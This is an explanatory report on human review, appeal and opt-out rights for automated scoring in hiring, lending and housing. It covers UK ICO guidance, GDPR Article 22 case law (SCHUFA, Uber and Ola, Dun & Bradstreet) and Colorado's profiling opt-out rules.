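# Human review and opt-out rights for automated decisions in hiring, credit and access to services

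## How automated scores enter decisions and where a person can step in

Automated decision-making is the use of software to score, rank or sort people when an organisation makes a consequential decision about them. This report calls a decision consequential if it grants, denies or materially changes someone's access to work, credit, housing, insurance, health care, education or public benefits. The software, which American state rules call automated decision-making technology (ADMT), takes in personal data and produces a score, ranking or recommendation used in the decision. The company that builds it is the developer, and the employer, bank or agency that uses it on people is the deployer.

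Lawmakers have mostly responded by requiring human involvement. Some rules require a person to take part in the original decision, some give the individual a right to human review afterwards, and some let the individual opt out of automation altogether. How much these rules help depends a good deal on when a person steps in and what they can still change. This is easiest to see by following two refusals from start to finish.

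### A rejected application and a declined loan

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, talked to more than 30 employers about their hiring software between March 2025 and January 2026. Its report, *Recruitment rewired*, came out in March 2026. The employers volunteered and chose what to show, and the ICO did not audit them. The report's *Key findings* chapter describes a company that receives about 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate places. At five minutes each, one recruiter would need about 21 working weeks to read them all, which helps explain why employers automate the early stages.

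A job applicant may first have to answer a few yes-or-no questions, known as "kill questions", about matters such as the right to work in the UK. A wrong answer ends the application. The ICO does not regard this rejection as a decision, because the software applies a fixed rule without evaluating the candidate. Profiling begins when candidates who pass take an online assessment. Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The software turns the answers into a "fit" score, using weights the recruiter chose beforehand for traits such as adaptability.

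If an applicant's score falls below a cut-off, the system may reject the application before any recruiter has looked at it, as the ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) explains. The applicant may learn little about how this happened. Most of the privacy notices the ICO reviewed were too general to tell candidates what the employer was doing with their information, and some employers only pointed to a third party's policy.

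A British applicant rejected by software has the right to ask how it reached the result, contest it, give their side and have a person review it. These rights apply only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Most of the employers believed that their managers made the decisions and the software only supported them, so they had not put the required safeguards in place, although many had ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision.

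In this American example, the loan starts with an application form and a credit report. A bank can use a generic scoring model, a partly customised one or its own, according to the *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007) of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises banks. The bank also chooses when to use the score in the process and sets the cut-off according to how much risk it will accept. The manual is old, but this arrangement doesn't depend on the type of model. The cut-off is therefore a business choice, not a finding about the borrower. If a bank raises its cut-off from 660 to 680, an applicant with a score of 670 goes from approved to declined, though nothing in their file has changed.

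An online application can get an immediate answer, and American law then regulates the notice more than the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an application has 30 days to send a notice that either gives the specific reasons or tells the applicant of the right to request them, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. If the refusal is based on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires further disclosures, which the Federal Reserve lists for its examiners. The lender must name the agency that supplied the report and state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot explain it. It must also tell the applicant of the right to a free copy of the report within 60 days and the right to dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete. The Fair Credit Reporting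 Act also requires notices after some insurance and employment decisions, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*.

So the borrower gets reasons and a way to correct the data, but neither notice gives them a right to have a loan officer review the decision. The dispute goes to the credit reporting agency and concerns its file. If a borrower missed payments during a year of illness that is now over, and the file records those missed payments accurately and completely, the borrower has nothing to dispute.

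### Four places for a person

A person can make the decision, using the score as one piece of evidence among several. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of its recruitment report, describes a recruiter who reviews every candidate's score, profile and answers, with the CVs also available, before deciding whether each one goes forward. Under article 22A of the UK's data protection law, a decision like this falls outside the rules on solely automated decisions, which apply where there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The ICO's test is whether the person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it.

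A person can also approve a decision that the software has in effect already made, as when a loan officer clears a queue of proposed refusals or a manager confirms a list of rejections. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, treats the moments before an output takes effect as the most consequential time for oversight, because someone can still prevent the harm (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). That seems right about timing, but it leaves open whether the approver will examine each case.

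A manager can shift between making decisions and approving automated ones without noticing. The ICO gives the example of a hiring manager whose dashboard marks candidates red, amber or green and also contains their full answers. She has been trained to review every candidate, but she reads the green candidates' answers properly, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the green candidates to have received a human decision and the red ones an automated decision, even though the same manager used the same dashboard for both. This matters for any law that depends on whether a human took part in a process, because the answer can differ between candidates, and those who are rejected are the most likely to have had no human involved in their decision.

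A person can also step in after the decision, when an applicant who knows the result asks for reconsideration. The reviewer then has the applicant's own account of what went wrong, which the software never had. Colorado's 2026 law, for example, requires this reviewer to have training, look at the evidence, not default to the software's output, and have authority to change the decision. This kind of review covers only the people who ask for it.

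Finally, a person can supervise the system as a whole rather than decide individual cases. They watch results in bulk, for instance to see whether the tool has grown less accurate or rejects one group more than another, and they can recalibrate it, retrain it or switch it off. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish this systemic oversight from correcting single outputs in real time, and add a compliance layer for officers who enforce legal and contractual duties. Supervision can fix a fault that no single file would reveal, but it comes too late for people already refused unless the organisation reopens their cases.

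Supervision also fails if the supervisors have no power. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, an external advisory group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

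Designing a tool does not by itself count as stepping in at any of these points. Specialists at several employers had helped configure the fit scores, but the ICO did not count this as involvement in the decisions, because it happened long before there was a candidate to decide about.

### Opting out and appealing

An applicant who opts out tells the employer or lender before the decision not to use the software on them, and a person decides some other way. An appeal reopens a decision after the software has been used. Lawmakers sometimes treat the two as substitutes, although they place different demands on everyone involved. California's rules, for example, let a business offer a human appeal instead of an opt-out under certain conditions.

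Someone who opts out must choose without knowing whether the score would have helped or hurt them, and the human process may be slower or harsher. Someone who appeals already knows the result and, if the notice was adequate, some of the reasons. An opt-out's usefulness therefore depends on the notice given before the decision, and an appeal's on the notice given after it. To offer an opt-out, the deployer must keep a manual process open to anyone who wants it, whereas appeals require human review only of the cases that people contest.

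The person deciding also sees different information. After an opt-out they should see no score, while a reviewer on appeal sees both a score and a refusal, perhaps a colleague's, and has to be willing to depart from both. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) holds that an appeal works only if someone other than the original decision-maker re-examines the case. It also warns against judging an appeals process by the number of appeals, because people may not know that the process exists or may fear that using it will count against them. Appeals also miss scores that were too generous, because the applicants who benefit from them don't complain.

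British law has recently moved towards letting people challenge automated decisions after they are made. Before the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation could make solely automated decisions with significant effects only if the person explicitly consented, a contract made it necessary, or the law required or authorised it. Those limits now apply only to decisions that use sensitive categories of data, such as health. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the ICO's description of the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". An ordinary job applicant is therefore now protected mostly by what they can do after a rejection.

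### Automation bias, rubber-stamping and the override rate

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output even when other available evidence contradicts it. Experience offers little protection. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists, both junior and senior, read mammograms much less accurately when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Rubber-stamping is approving outputs without an examination that could have changed the decision. Automation bias is one cause, but a reviewer who knows the software has faults will also rubber-stamp if she has too many files to examine properly or a manager who dislikes exceptions. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It treats automation bias as a behaviour and, drawing on researcher Ben Green's 2022 work, describes an institutional pattern in which official policies on human oversight of government algorithms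 work as rubber stamps.

The usual evidence for rubber-stamping is a low override rate, the share of automated outputs that human decision-makers change. On its own it proves little, and some arithmetic shows why. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer changes, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes by mistake. Then:

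override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The override rate, the share of automated decisions that reviewers reverse, does not by itself show whether review works. If the software is wrong in 2% of cases and a careful reviewer catches every error and adds none, the override rate is 2%. It is also 2% if the software is wrong in 20% of cases and the reviewer catches one error in ten, which leaves 18 people in every 100 with a wrong decision. A reviewer who opened no files and reversed one decision in fifty at random would also have a 2% override rate, whatever the quality of the software.

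A high override rate is no more reassuring than a low one, because it may mean that reviewers are alert, that the tool is bad, or that reviewers are overruling a good tool. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes override frequency among its suggested measures, but it also advises that a system needing frequent correction is deficient and should stay out of use until the organisation has dealt with the risks. Interpreting the rate requires at least a rough independent estimate of *e* and *d*. Two methods in the checklist help with this: planting known errors among the cases to see whether reviewers notice them, and auditing a sample of past decisions.

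In hiring and lending, even *e* is hard to determine. The organisation doesn't see how a rejected applicant would have done the job or whether a declined borrower would have repaid, so it seldom finds out which of its refusals were mistakes.

### The reasons for human review, and the main doubt

The most common argument for a human reviewer is that software makes errors and a person may catch them. A related argument is that some cases don't fit the software, even when it works as its designers intended, because the data leave something out. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that should pass a claim to an official when income records conflict with what the claimant declared, or when no document shows the claimant's hardship.

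Accountability is another reason to involve a person, because someone should be able to explain the decision and answer for it. But a reviewer who has the responsibility without the time or authority just gives the organisation someone to blame, and the EDPS cautions against using human involvement to deflect accountability.

The argument from dignity holds that a person who loses a job or a benefit should be able to put their case to another person, even if the software makes fewer mistakes than the official. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* describes the objection process as restoring human status and dignity. A hearing that could never change the result would seem to offer little dignity, so this argument also requires a reviewer with real power to decide.

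The main doubt about human review is whether people catch enough errors to justify its drawbacks. Review takes time, two reviewers may treat the same file differently, and reviewers can overrule the software when it was right. Gaube and colleagues point to research in which human oversight introduced inaccuracies and biases of its own, and worry that badly designed oversight gives an illusion of control. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, writing about industrial process control, observed that organisations install automation because it does a job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. A loan officer who has to check a credit model against the same credit report is in much the same position, unless the bank gives her information that the model did not have.

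## European courts on human involvement that does not count

In the European Union, an applicant's rights can depend on whether a check like that loan officer's counts as human involvement. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts consequential decisions that software makes alone. If a person takes a real part in the decision, the restriction does not apply, and the applicant loses several rights that go with it. Banks and employers therefore have a reason to point to an employee somewhere in the process, and courts have had to decide when that employee's part in the decision is enough to avoid the restriction.

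### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing", including profiling, that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention.

An organisation can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards. To use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, in these decisions, the organisation also needs explicit consent or a substantial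 public interest with a basis in law.

Suppose an online lender refuses a loan automatically and relies on the contract ground. The applicant can ask for a member of staff to intervene, explain that the missed payments on her file date from an illness, and contest the refusal. She can also ask the lender under Article 15 for "meaningful information about the logic involved". If a loan officer had really decided her application, Article 22 would give her none of the first three rights, and she might not get that information either. She could still ask for a copy of her data and have mistakes in it corrected, as anyone can.

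Regulators' plain-language summaries make these two cases look easy to tell apart. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* describes processing as automated if it happens "without human intervention". The ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, written for the UK's former version of Article 22, uses the phrase "without any human involvement". Read literally, these descriptions would let an organisation avoid Article 22 by having one employee click "confirm".

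European regulators had already rejected that reading in joint guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) summarises their test as requiring more than symbolic involvement, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Under the guidelines, the reviewer should also consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies automated profiles and has no actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. But guidelines don't bind courts, and for the first five years of the GDPR it was unclear how the EU's highest court would interpret "solely".

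### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, first ruled on Article 22 in December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen*. Lawyers usually call the case SCHUFA, after the German credit information agency whose scoring OQ had challenged.

SCHUFA estimates how likely a consumer is to repay a loan by placing them in a group of people with comparable characteristics and looking at how that group behaved. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but would not disclose the factors it used or their weights because it considered these trade secrets. It added that its contractual partners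 made the actual decisions.

OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in 2020, and she took the case to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

The CJEU held that a credit agency makes a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly". The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the CJEU read the word broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. The requirement that the decision be based "solely" on automated processing caused little difficulty, since SCHUFA produced the score by automated means. To assess the effect on the applicant, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse the loan "in almost all cases" if the score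 is too low, which meant that the score played a determining role.

The court also worried that people like OQ could be left without an explanation of the scoring logic. If the bank alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed her one, and the bank could not have given her one, because lenders generally don't know how the agency calculates its scores. Two companies could then avoid accounting for a decision by splitting it between them.

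The CJEU placed the decision at the point when SCHUFA calculated the score, when no bank employee was involved. It did not consider how long anyone at the bank had looked at the file, or whether they had the authority to approve the loan. What the employee does matters only as evidence of how strongly the bank draws on the score. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, even if humans took part in the banks' decisions, they followed the scores in almost all of them. A credit agency can therefore no longer answer a complaint simply by saying that a bank employee decided. As Boardman notes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, the duties under Article 22 now fall on the agency as well as the lender.

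"Draws strongly" measures how closely the lender follows the score, not how well its staff review it. Two banks might each refuse 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores. Staff at the first click through a list of refusals, while staff at the second read payslips and bank statements and conclude that the score was right in those 98 cases. The CJEU's wording could cover the scores sent to both. The second bank might argue that it relies on its own investigation, but the judgment gives no method for distinguishing the two banks and no percentage at which reliance becomes strong.

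It is also uncertain how far the ruling reaches beyond credit agencies. The CJEU stressed that three parties were involved. A bank that builds its own scoring model can explain it, so the worry about a gap in legal protection mostly disappears, and the question is again what the bank's employees do. Hiring software may be closer to SCHUFA, because an outside developer produces a "fit" score and an employer acts on it, but a software company that only follows an employer's instructions is in a different legal position from SCHUFA, which was responsible in its own right for the data it processed. Hamburg's data protection authority nevertheless drew a broad conclusion on the day of the judgment, comparing AI systems that prepare decisions for others with credit agencies, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg* report.

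The ruling did not ban credit scoring, but SCHUFA needed one of the three grounds for it. The Wiesbaden court thought that only a provision of German data protection law could supply one, and seriously doubted that it did, because the provision regulates the use of a score and not its production. The CJEU left this for the German court to settle, but specified that any national law authorising automated scoring must provide for human intervention, a chance for people to state their view and a way to challenge the result.

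### The Uber and Ola drivers

Eight months before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal directly examined what human reviewers did. Drivers supported by the App Drivers & Couriers Union had brought three linked cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one, four drivers challenged Uber's decision to deactivate their accounts for fraud, which had cost them an important source of income. Uber had told each driver that the decision was final.

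According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's note on the case, Uber argued that software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to analyse facts and circumstances beyond the software's information before they confirmed or ruled out fraud. The two employees had to agree, according to De Clercq, another law firm. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted that this was "meaningful human intervention" and rejected the drivers' claim.

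On paper, Uber's human review was better than most, with a specialist team, a duty to look beyond the software and a requirement that two people agree. The appeal court wanted evidence that any of this had happened in these cases. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the judgment, the team was in Kraków and Uber did not show that its manual investigations were "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures for drivers the team had contacted between a temporary block and a final decision.

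Three of the four drivers had received messages with no details of what they had supposedly done. The court saw no evidence that Uber had contacted them or given them any other chance to respond, and Uber did not explain how its staff had influenced the outcome. The court held that these three deactivations were solely automated and that Uber had breached Article 22. Turner (2023), a barrister, points out that this overturned the district court's decision on this point.

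The fourth driver lost because the court found it sufficiently plausible that a person had really intervened. Uber said it had held a personal interview with this driver before the deactivation, and nobody disputed that. The same software and risk team therefore produced three automated decisions and one human one. As with the ICO's hiring manager and her dashboard, the legal answer depends on what happened to each person, whatever the company's procedure requires.

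The court found only that Uber had failed to show that its reviewers did more than approve everything the software flagged. A company whose reviewers were diligent but kept no records might also have lost, so companies have a good reason to record what their reviewers looked at and why they agreed. The interview is weaker evidence than it may seem, because an employee can interview a driver after making up their mind, or without the power to stop the deactivation. That power is part of the regulators' test, but in BDK Advokati's account the court inferred real intervention from the fact that the interview took place.

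In the Ola case, drivers had asked for information about a "fraud probability score", an earnings profile and how Ola allocated rides. In 2021 the district court ordered Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision, which van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe as the first time a Dutch court recognised a right to such an explanation. The appeal court held that Ola had wrongly rejected the drivers' requests. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the case, a driver must receive enough information to understand the reasons for a decision or to challenge it.

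### What a person needs to know to contest a decision

A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know the reasons for it. A driver accused of unspecified fraud can only deny it in general terms. If he knows that the software flagged him for three cancelled trips on one evening, he can produce a receipt for the car repair that caused them.

Metikoš reports that the Amsterdam court asked for the factors behind a decision and their respective weight at an aggregate level. Uber and Ola replied that disclosure would expose trade secrets, and Uber argued that it would also help fraudsters get around its checks. The concern about fraud is reasonable, since a driver who knows the exact threshold can stay just below it. But the companies had refused to disclose anything, and the court found this neither proportionate nor necessary because they could have given a partial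 explanation.

In February 2025 the CJEU dealt with the same conflict in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C-203/22), better known as Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found the customer not creditworthy enough. The CJEU held that such a customer can require an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data to reach the result. It connected this explanation to the rights in Article 22, since people need to understand an automated decision before they can express a view on it or contest it.

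The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so sending the customer a complex formula or an algorithm is not enough. The court thought it might suffice to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. For example, a bank with a cut-off of 680 might tell a borrower who scored 670 that she would have scored 690 without one recorded missed payment. She then knows which entry to check and what to tell the reviewer. A ranked list of twenty factors might be just as accurate but much less useful to her.

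The CJEU also ruled that a company cannot decide for itself what to withhold as a trade secret, as SCHUFA had done when it told OQ that the weights were secret. A company that believes an explanation would reveal protected information must give that information to the regulator or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

A court order to explain automated decisions doesn't guarantee an explanation. In October 2023, more than two and a half years after the first ruling, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Uber had not complied with the appeal court's order to explain its automated decisions to two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. It ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to the ADCU union's own report, *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*.

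### The UK's new test and the proposed EU change

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU. EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making* records that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, while the original remains in force in the EU. The Act lifted most of the old limits but also tightened the definition of a solely automated decision, which is now one with "no meaningful human involvement". This puts into statute roughly the test that European regulators had set out in guidelines and the Amsterdam court had applied to Uber.

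Article 22A requires anyone applying this definition to also consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, which makes it harder to treat signing off on a score as meaningful involvement. Article 22C contains the safeguards that British job applicants can use after an automated rejection. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation whether particular kinds of involvement count as meaningful, so a government could narrow or widen the test without a new Act.

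The ICO has consulted on draft guidance for the new articles, and its 2026 recruitment report shows how it interprets them. It requires that the human reviewer be able to influence the decision before it takes effect. So a recruiter who reconsiders a rejection a week later doesn't turn the original rejection into a human decision, though this may provide the human intervention that the law requires.

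The case of the three Uber drivers shows how far EU and UK law have diverged. In the EU, if a court finds that the human review was symbolic, the deactivation is unlawful unless Uber can rely on a contract, a law or consent. Under the UK's new articles, Uber could usually still automate the decision after such a finding, provided it used no sensitive data, told the drivers about the decision, let them respond and let a person reconsider it. UK courts can take account of SCHUFA, but it doesn't bind them, because the CJEU decided it after Brexit.

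The EU may loosen its rule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, to rewrite the opening of Article 22 as a list of the conditions under which organisations may make solely automated decisions. The three grounds would stay, but a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it, so a bank would not lose this ground merely because it employs loan officers. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, would have to agree to any change.

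The proposal would probably give banks less reason to pretend that an employee made the decision, because they could openly automate loan decisions under the contract ground. Applicants would keep the right to human intervention afterwards, but Article 22 would put less pressure on banks to have a person decide in the first place.

### How much the word "solely" still lets through

According to Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, lawyers worried well before SCHUFA that the word "solely" would let a company avoid the rule just by putting an employee between the score and the applicant. The Amsterdam ruling deals with an employee who, as far as anyone can prove, did nothing, and SCHUFA deals with bought-in scores that a lender almost always follows. Neither ruling covers a recruiter who reads every application with some care but sees the software's ranking first and seldom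 departs from it.

Metikoš considers the main weakness of the Amsterdam judgments to be that the court limited the right to an explanation under Article 15 of the GDPR to solely automated decisions. In many cases, a person makes the final decision but an algorithm still plays a crucial part. He argues that the GDPR's wording allows a broader reading, and that the Austrian data protection authority adopted one in 2020 when it granted a request for information about a decision that was not fully automated. The CJEU's Dun & Bradstreet ruling concerned a decision covered by Article 22, so it did not help people affected by decisions outside that article. Article 86 of the EU AI Act now gives some of these people a separate right to an explanation.

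This gives employers a strange incentive to add a hurried human decision. An employer that fully automates its rejections owes candidates an explanation, a hearing and a human reviewer. If a recruiter makes a real but hurried decision on each candidate, the employer owes none of these under Article 22, even though the recruiter may follow the same score and make the same mistakes. Article 22 treats the human decision as the protection, but it protects candidates only if the recruiter is good at catching the software's errors.

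Applicants also have trouble finding out which kind of decision they received, because a rejection email looks the same whether a recruiter spent ten minutes on the application or two seconds. The Uber drivers discovered how little the company could prove because they had a union behind them and took the case to appeal. A job applicant who has missed out on one interview is unlikely to do the same. The prohibition applies even if nobody complains, so a regulator could inspect the records on its own initiative. It would have to look at individual cases rather than rely on written protocols, since Uber's protocols satisfied the district court.

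Human review is hardly practical for some decisions. In *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of its writ against Uber, the Dutch foundation WIE International claims that the company breaches Article 22 by using software to set drivers' pay for each trip and choose who is offered it. The foundation cites a preliminary estimate it commissioned from the consultancy Oxera, which found that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset now earn less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. The summary mentions no court ruling that accepts these claims. Drivers have only seconds to accept an offer, so an employee could not seriously review each one first. The foundation is asking the court to stop the automated decisions and compensate the drivers, not to require human review.

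## Colorado's right to opt out of profiling

Colorado lets a business profile an applicant until that person opts out, whereas European law forbids some automated decisions even if no one objects. An applicant who opts out in time can sometimes prevent the business from using profiling in the decision at all.

Colorado's right to opt out of profiling comes from the Colorado Privacy Act, a general data protection law. The governor signed it in July 2021 and it took effect on 1 July 2023, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Colorado Privacy Act*. The state's two later laws on artificial intelligence did not create an opt-out. The legislature passed the first, Senate Bill 24-205, in 2024 and replaced it in 2026 with Senate Bill 26-189, which provides for human review after an adverse decision.

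The Colorado Revised Statutes set out the right to opt out of profiling in *C.R.S. Section 6-1-1306*, alongside the rights to opt out of targeted advertising and the sale of personal data. The profiling right applies to profiling that furthers "decisions that produce legal or similarly significant effects". That phrase resembles the GDPR's, but Colorado defines it with a list in *C.R.S. Section 6-1-1303*: decisions that result in the provision or denial of financial or lending services, housing, insurance, education, criminal justice, employment opportunities, health care, or access to essential goods or services.

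Colorado's statute doesn't use the word "solely", which caused many problems in Europe. Read on its own, the statute would let a person opt out of profiling even if an employee made the final decision. The state's regulations removed much of that right.

### Three kinds of automated processing

The Colorado Department of Law, the attorney general's office, wrote the *Colorado Privacy Act Regulations* to implement the Act. The regulations sort automated processing into three classes according to the role a person plays in it. Rule 2.02 defines the classes, and rule 9.04 sets out which opt-out requests a business must honour.

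| Class | What a person does | If someone opts out |
|---|---|---|
| Solely automated processing | Nothing: there is no human review, oversight, involvement or intervention | The business must honour the request |
| Human reviewed automated processing | Reviews the processing, but without meaningful consideration | The business must honour the request |
| Human involved automated processing | Gives meaningful consideration to the data or the output, and has authority to change or influence the outcome | The business may refuse, but must explain itself |

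Colorado has a separate class for "human reviewed" processing, which roughly means rubber-stamping. European regulators and the Amsterdam court had to interpret "solely" broadly to cover a purely symbolic review. If a leasing agent in Colorado gets a list of 200 scored applications for flats and clicks "confirm" on the 150 that the software marked for refusal, those 150 applicants still have the right to opt out.

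The line between "human reviewed" and "human involved" is harder to draw, because the rules never define "meaningful consideration". They add only that reviewing an output without meaningful consideration is not enough, which is circular. The reviewer can also consider either the data or the output. A leasing agent who thinks hard about a score but never opens the application behind it therefore seems to meet the "human involved" definition, as long as she can influence the result. So does one who reads everything carefully but always follows the software because she trusts it more than her own judgment. The definition requires attention and authority, but it doesn't require the reviewer to have any information that the software lacked. The department added provisions on opinion letters and interpretive guidance in December 2024, according to Byte Back's *New Colorado Privacy Act Rules Adopted*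 (2024), and these may eventually settle some doubtful cases.

Timing is also a problem, because a business must offer the opt-out at or before the time it does the profiling. No employee has looked at the file yet, so nobody can know how much thought it will get. The ICO's hiring manager studied the candidates marked green and barely glanced at the red ones. A business with a manager like her would probably describe its whole process as "human involved" and refuse every opt-out, including those from people whose files she was never going to read. The Amsterdam court could look back at what Uber's staff had done for each driver, but a Colorado business has to predict what its staff will do, and it has an obvious interest in predicting careful review.

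The attorney general can check that prediction against the data protection assessments the rules require. A business must write one before it starts profiling that carries a foreseeable risk of unfair treatment, unlawful disparate impact or other substantial injury. This duty applies to all three classes, so a business can't avoid it by adding a reviewer. The assessment must describe the degree and details of any human involvement and how the business tests the system for fairness. For profiling behind the decisions on the statutory list, the business must update the assessment at least once a year and provide it within 30 days if the attorney general asks. An assessment can still describe careful human review that doesn't take place, much as Uber's protocols did.

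### What a business does with a request

If the business has to honour the opt-out, rule 4.03 requires it to stop processing the person's data for that purpose as soon as feasibly possible and without undue delay. It must also tell any contractors that process the data on its behalf to stop.

Neither rule 4.03 nor rule 9.04 specifies how the business should then decide the application. An employee might read a rental applicant's file carefully after an opt-out, or the application might join a slow queue that staff have little reason to clear. Rule 9.05 also lets the business ask an applicant who has opted out to consent to the profiling. The request must explain which decision is at stake, what data the business uses, how the profiling works, why it is relevant and what part a person plays. Consent must be freely given, but an applicant who needs somewhere to live next month may not feel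 free to refuse if that means waiting in the queue.

If the business refuses because a person is involved, rule 9.04(C) requires it to give the applicant:

- the decision for which it uses the profiling
- the categories of personal data involved
- a plain-language explanation of the logic
- a plain-language explanation of the role of meaningful human involvement
- how it uses the profiling in reaching the decision
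- the benefits and potential consequences of the decision
- how to correct or delete the data.

A link to the privacy notice will do if the notice already contains all this, and the business can leave out trade secrets.

This is more than many Europeans get, since they can lose the explanation when a human is meaningfully involved in the decision, whereas in Colorado an employee's involvement triggers it. But a general description of the logic, copied from a privacy notice, doesn't tell a tenant which of her records counted against her. She would do better to make an access request as well, because rule 4.04 includes final profiling decisions and inferences in the personal data that a business must disclose to her.

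Someone whose opt-out request is refused can appeal within the company, but the appeal covers only that refusal, not the decision to deny her the flat. The company has up to 45 days to refuse the request and another 45 to answer the appeal, plus a 60-day extension if the matter is complex. The process can therefore take 150 days, not counting the time she takes to write the appeal. If she loses, the company must tell her that she can contact the attorney general. Most decisions about flats, loans and jobs are made long before then, so the opt-out is only practical if the company grants it quickly.

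Under the Act, opting out of profiling is also harder than opting out of targeted advertising. Since July 2024, businesses that sell personal data or use it for targeted advertising have had to honour a universal opt-out signal, such as a browser setting that a person switches on once. That duty doesn't extend to profiling, so a person generally has to opt out with each company separately.

### A job applicant, a borrower and a tenant

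The statute's list of decisions covers most of what this report calls consequential decisions, but separate exclusions deny the opt-out right to most of the people the list appears to protect.

A job applicant whom an employer's software has scored and rejected has no right to opt out, even if nobody at the company ever saw her application. The list of covered decisions includes "employment opportunities", and the regulations repeat the phrase. But the right belongs to a "consumer", and the statute's definition excludes anyone acting in an employment context or as a job applicant. *C.R.S. Section 6-1-1304* separately excludes data that a business maintains for employment records, which the regulations define to include hiring. It isn't clear who could use the right for an employment decision. Perhaps it covers someone whom a platform has profiled and left out of a job opportunity before they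 applied for anything, but that is a guess at what the legislature intended.

From January 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) will lift the exclusions for job applicants and employment records, but only for the right to correct inaccurate data. Applicants will still be unable to opt out of profiling.

Borrowers are no better off. Although "financial or lending services" come first on the list, the Act doesn't apply to a financial institution, or its affiliate, that is subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on how such institutions handle customer information. The exclusion depends on the type of lender, regardless of which data it uses or whether a loan officer reads the file. An article in the magazine of the Colorado Bankers Association called this "blanket exemption" good news for banks.

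The Act also excludes a credit reporting agency's activities, and a lender's use of its reports, to the extent that the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates them. OQ, the woman who challenged SCHUFA's scoring in Germany, probably could not have opted out of either the agency's scoring or the bank's use of the score in Colorado.

The argument for excluding banks is that federal law already regulates them. Tech Policy Press' *Managing Expectations* disputes this because most of the federal privacy laws are antiquated and protect people less than the state laws that defer to them. It adds that some, including the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, set only a minimum, so a state could go further. The borrower's case supports the objection. Federal law gives her reasons for a refusal and a way to dispute her credit file, but neither it nor Colorado's law, given the exclusion, lets her keep the score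 out of the decision.

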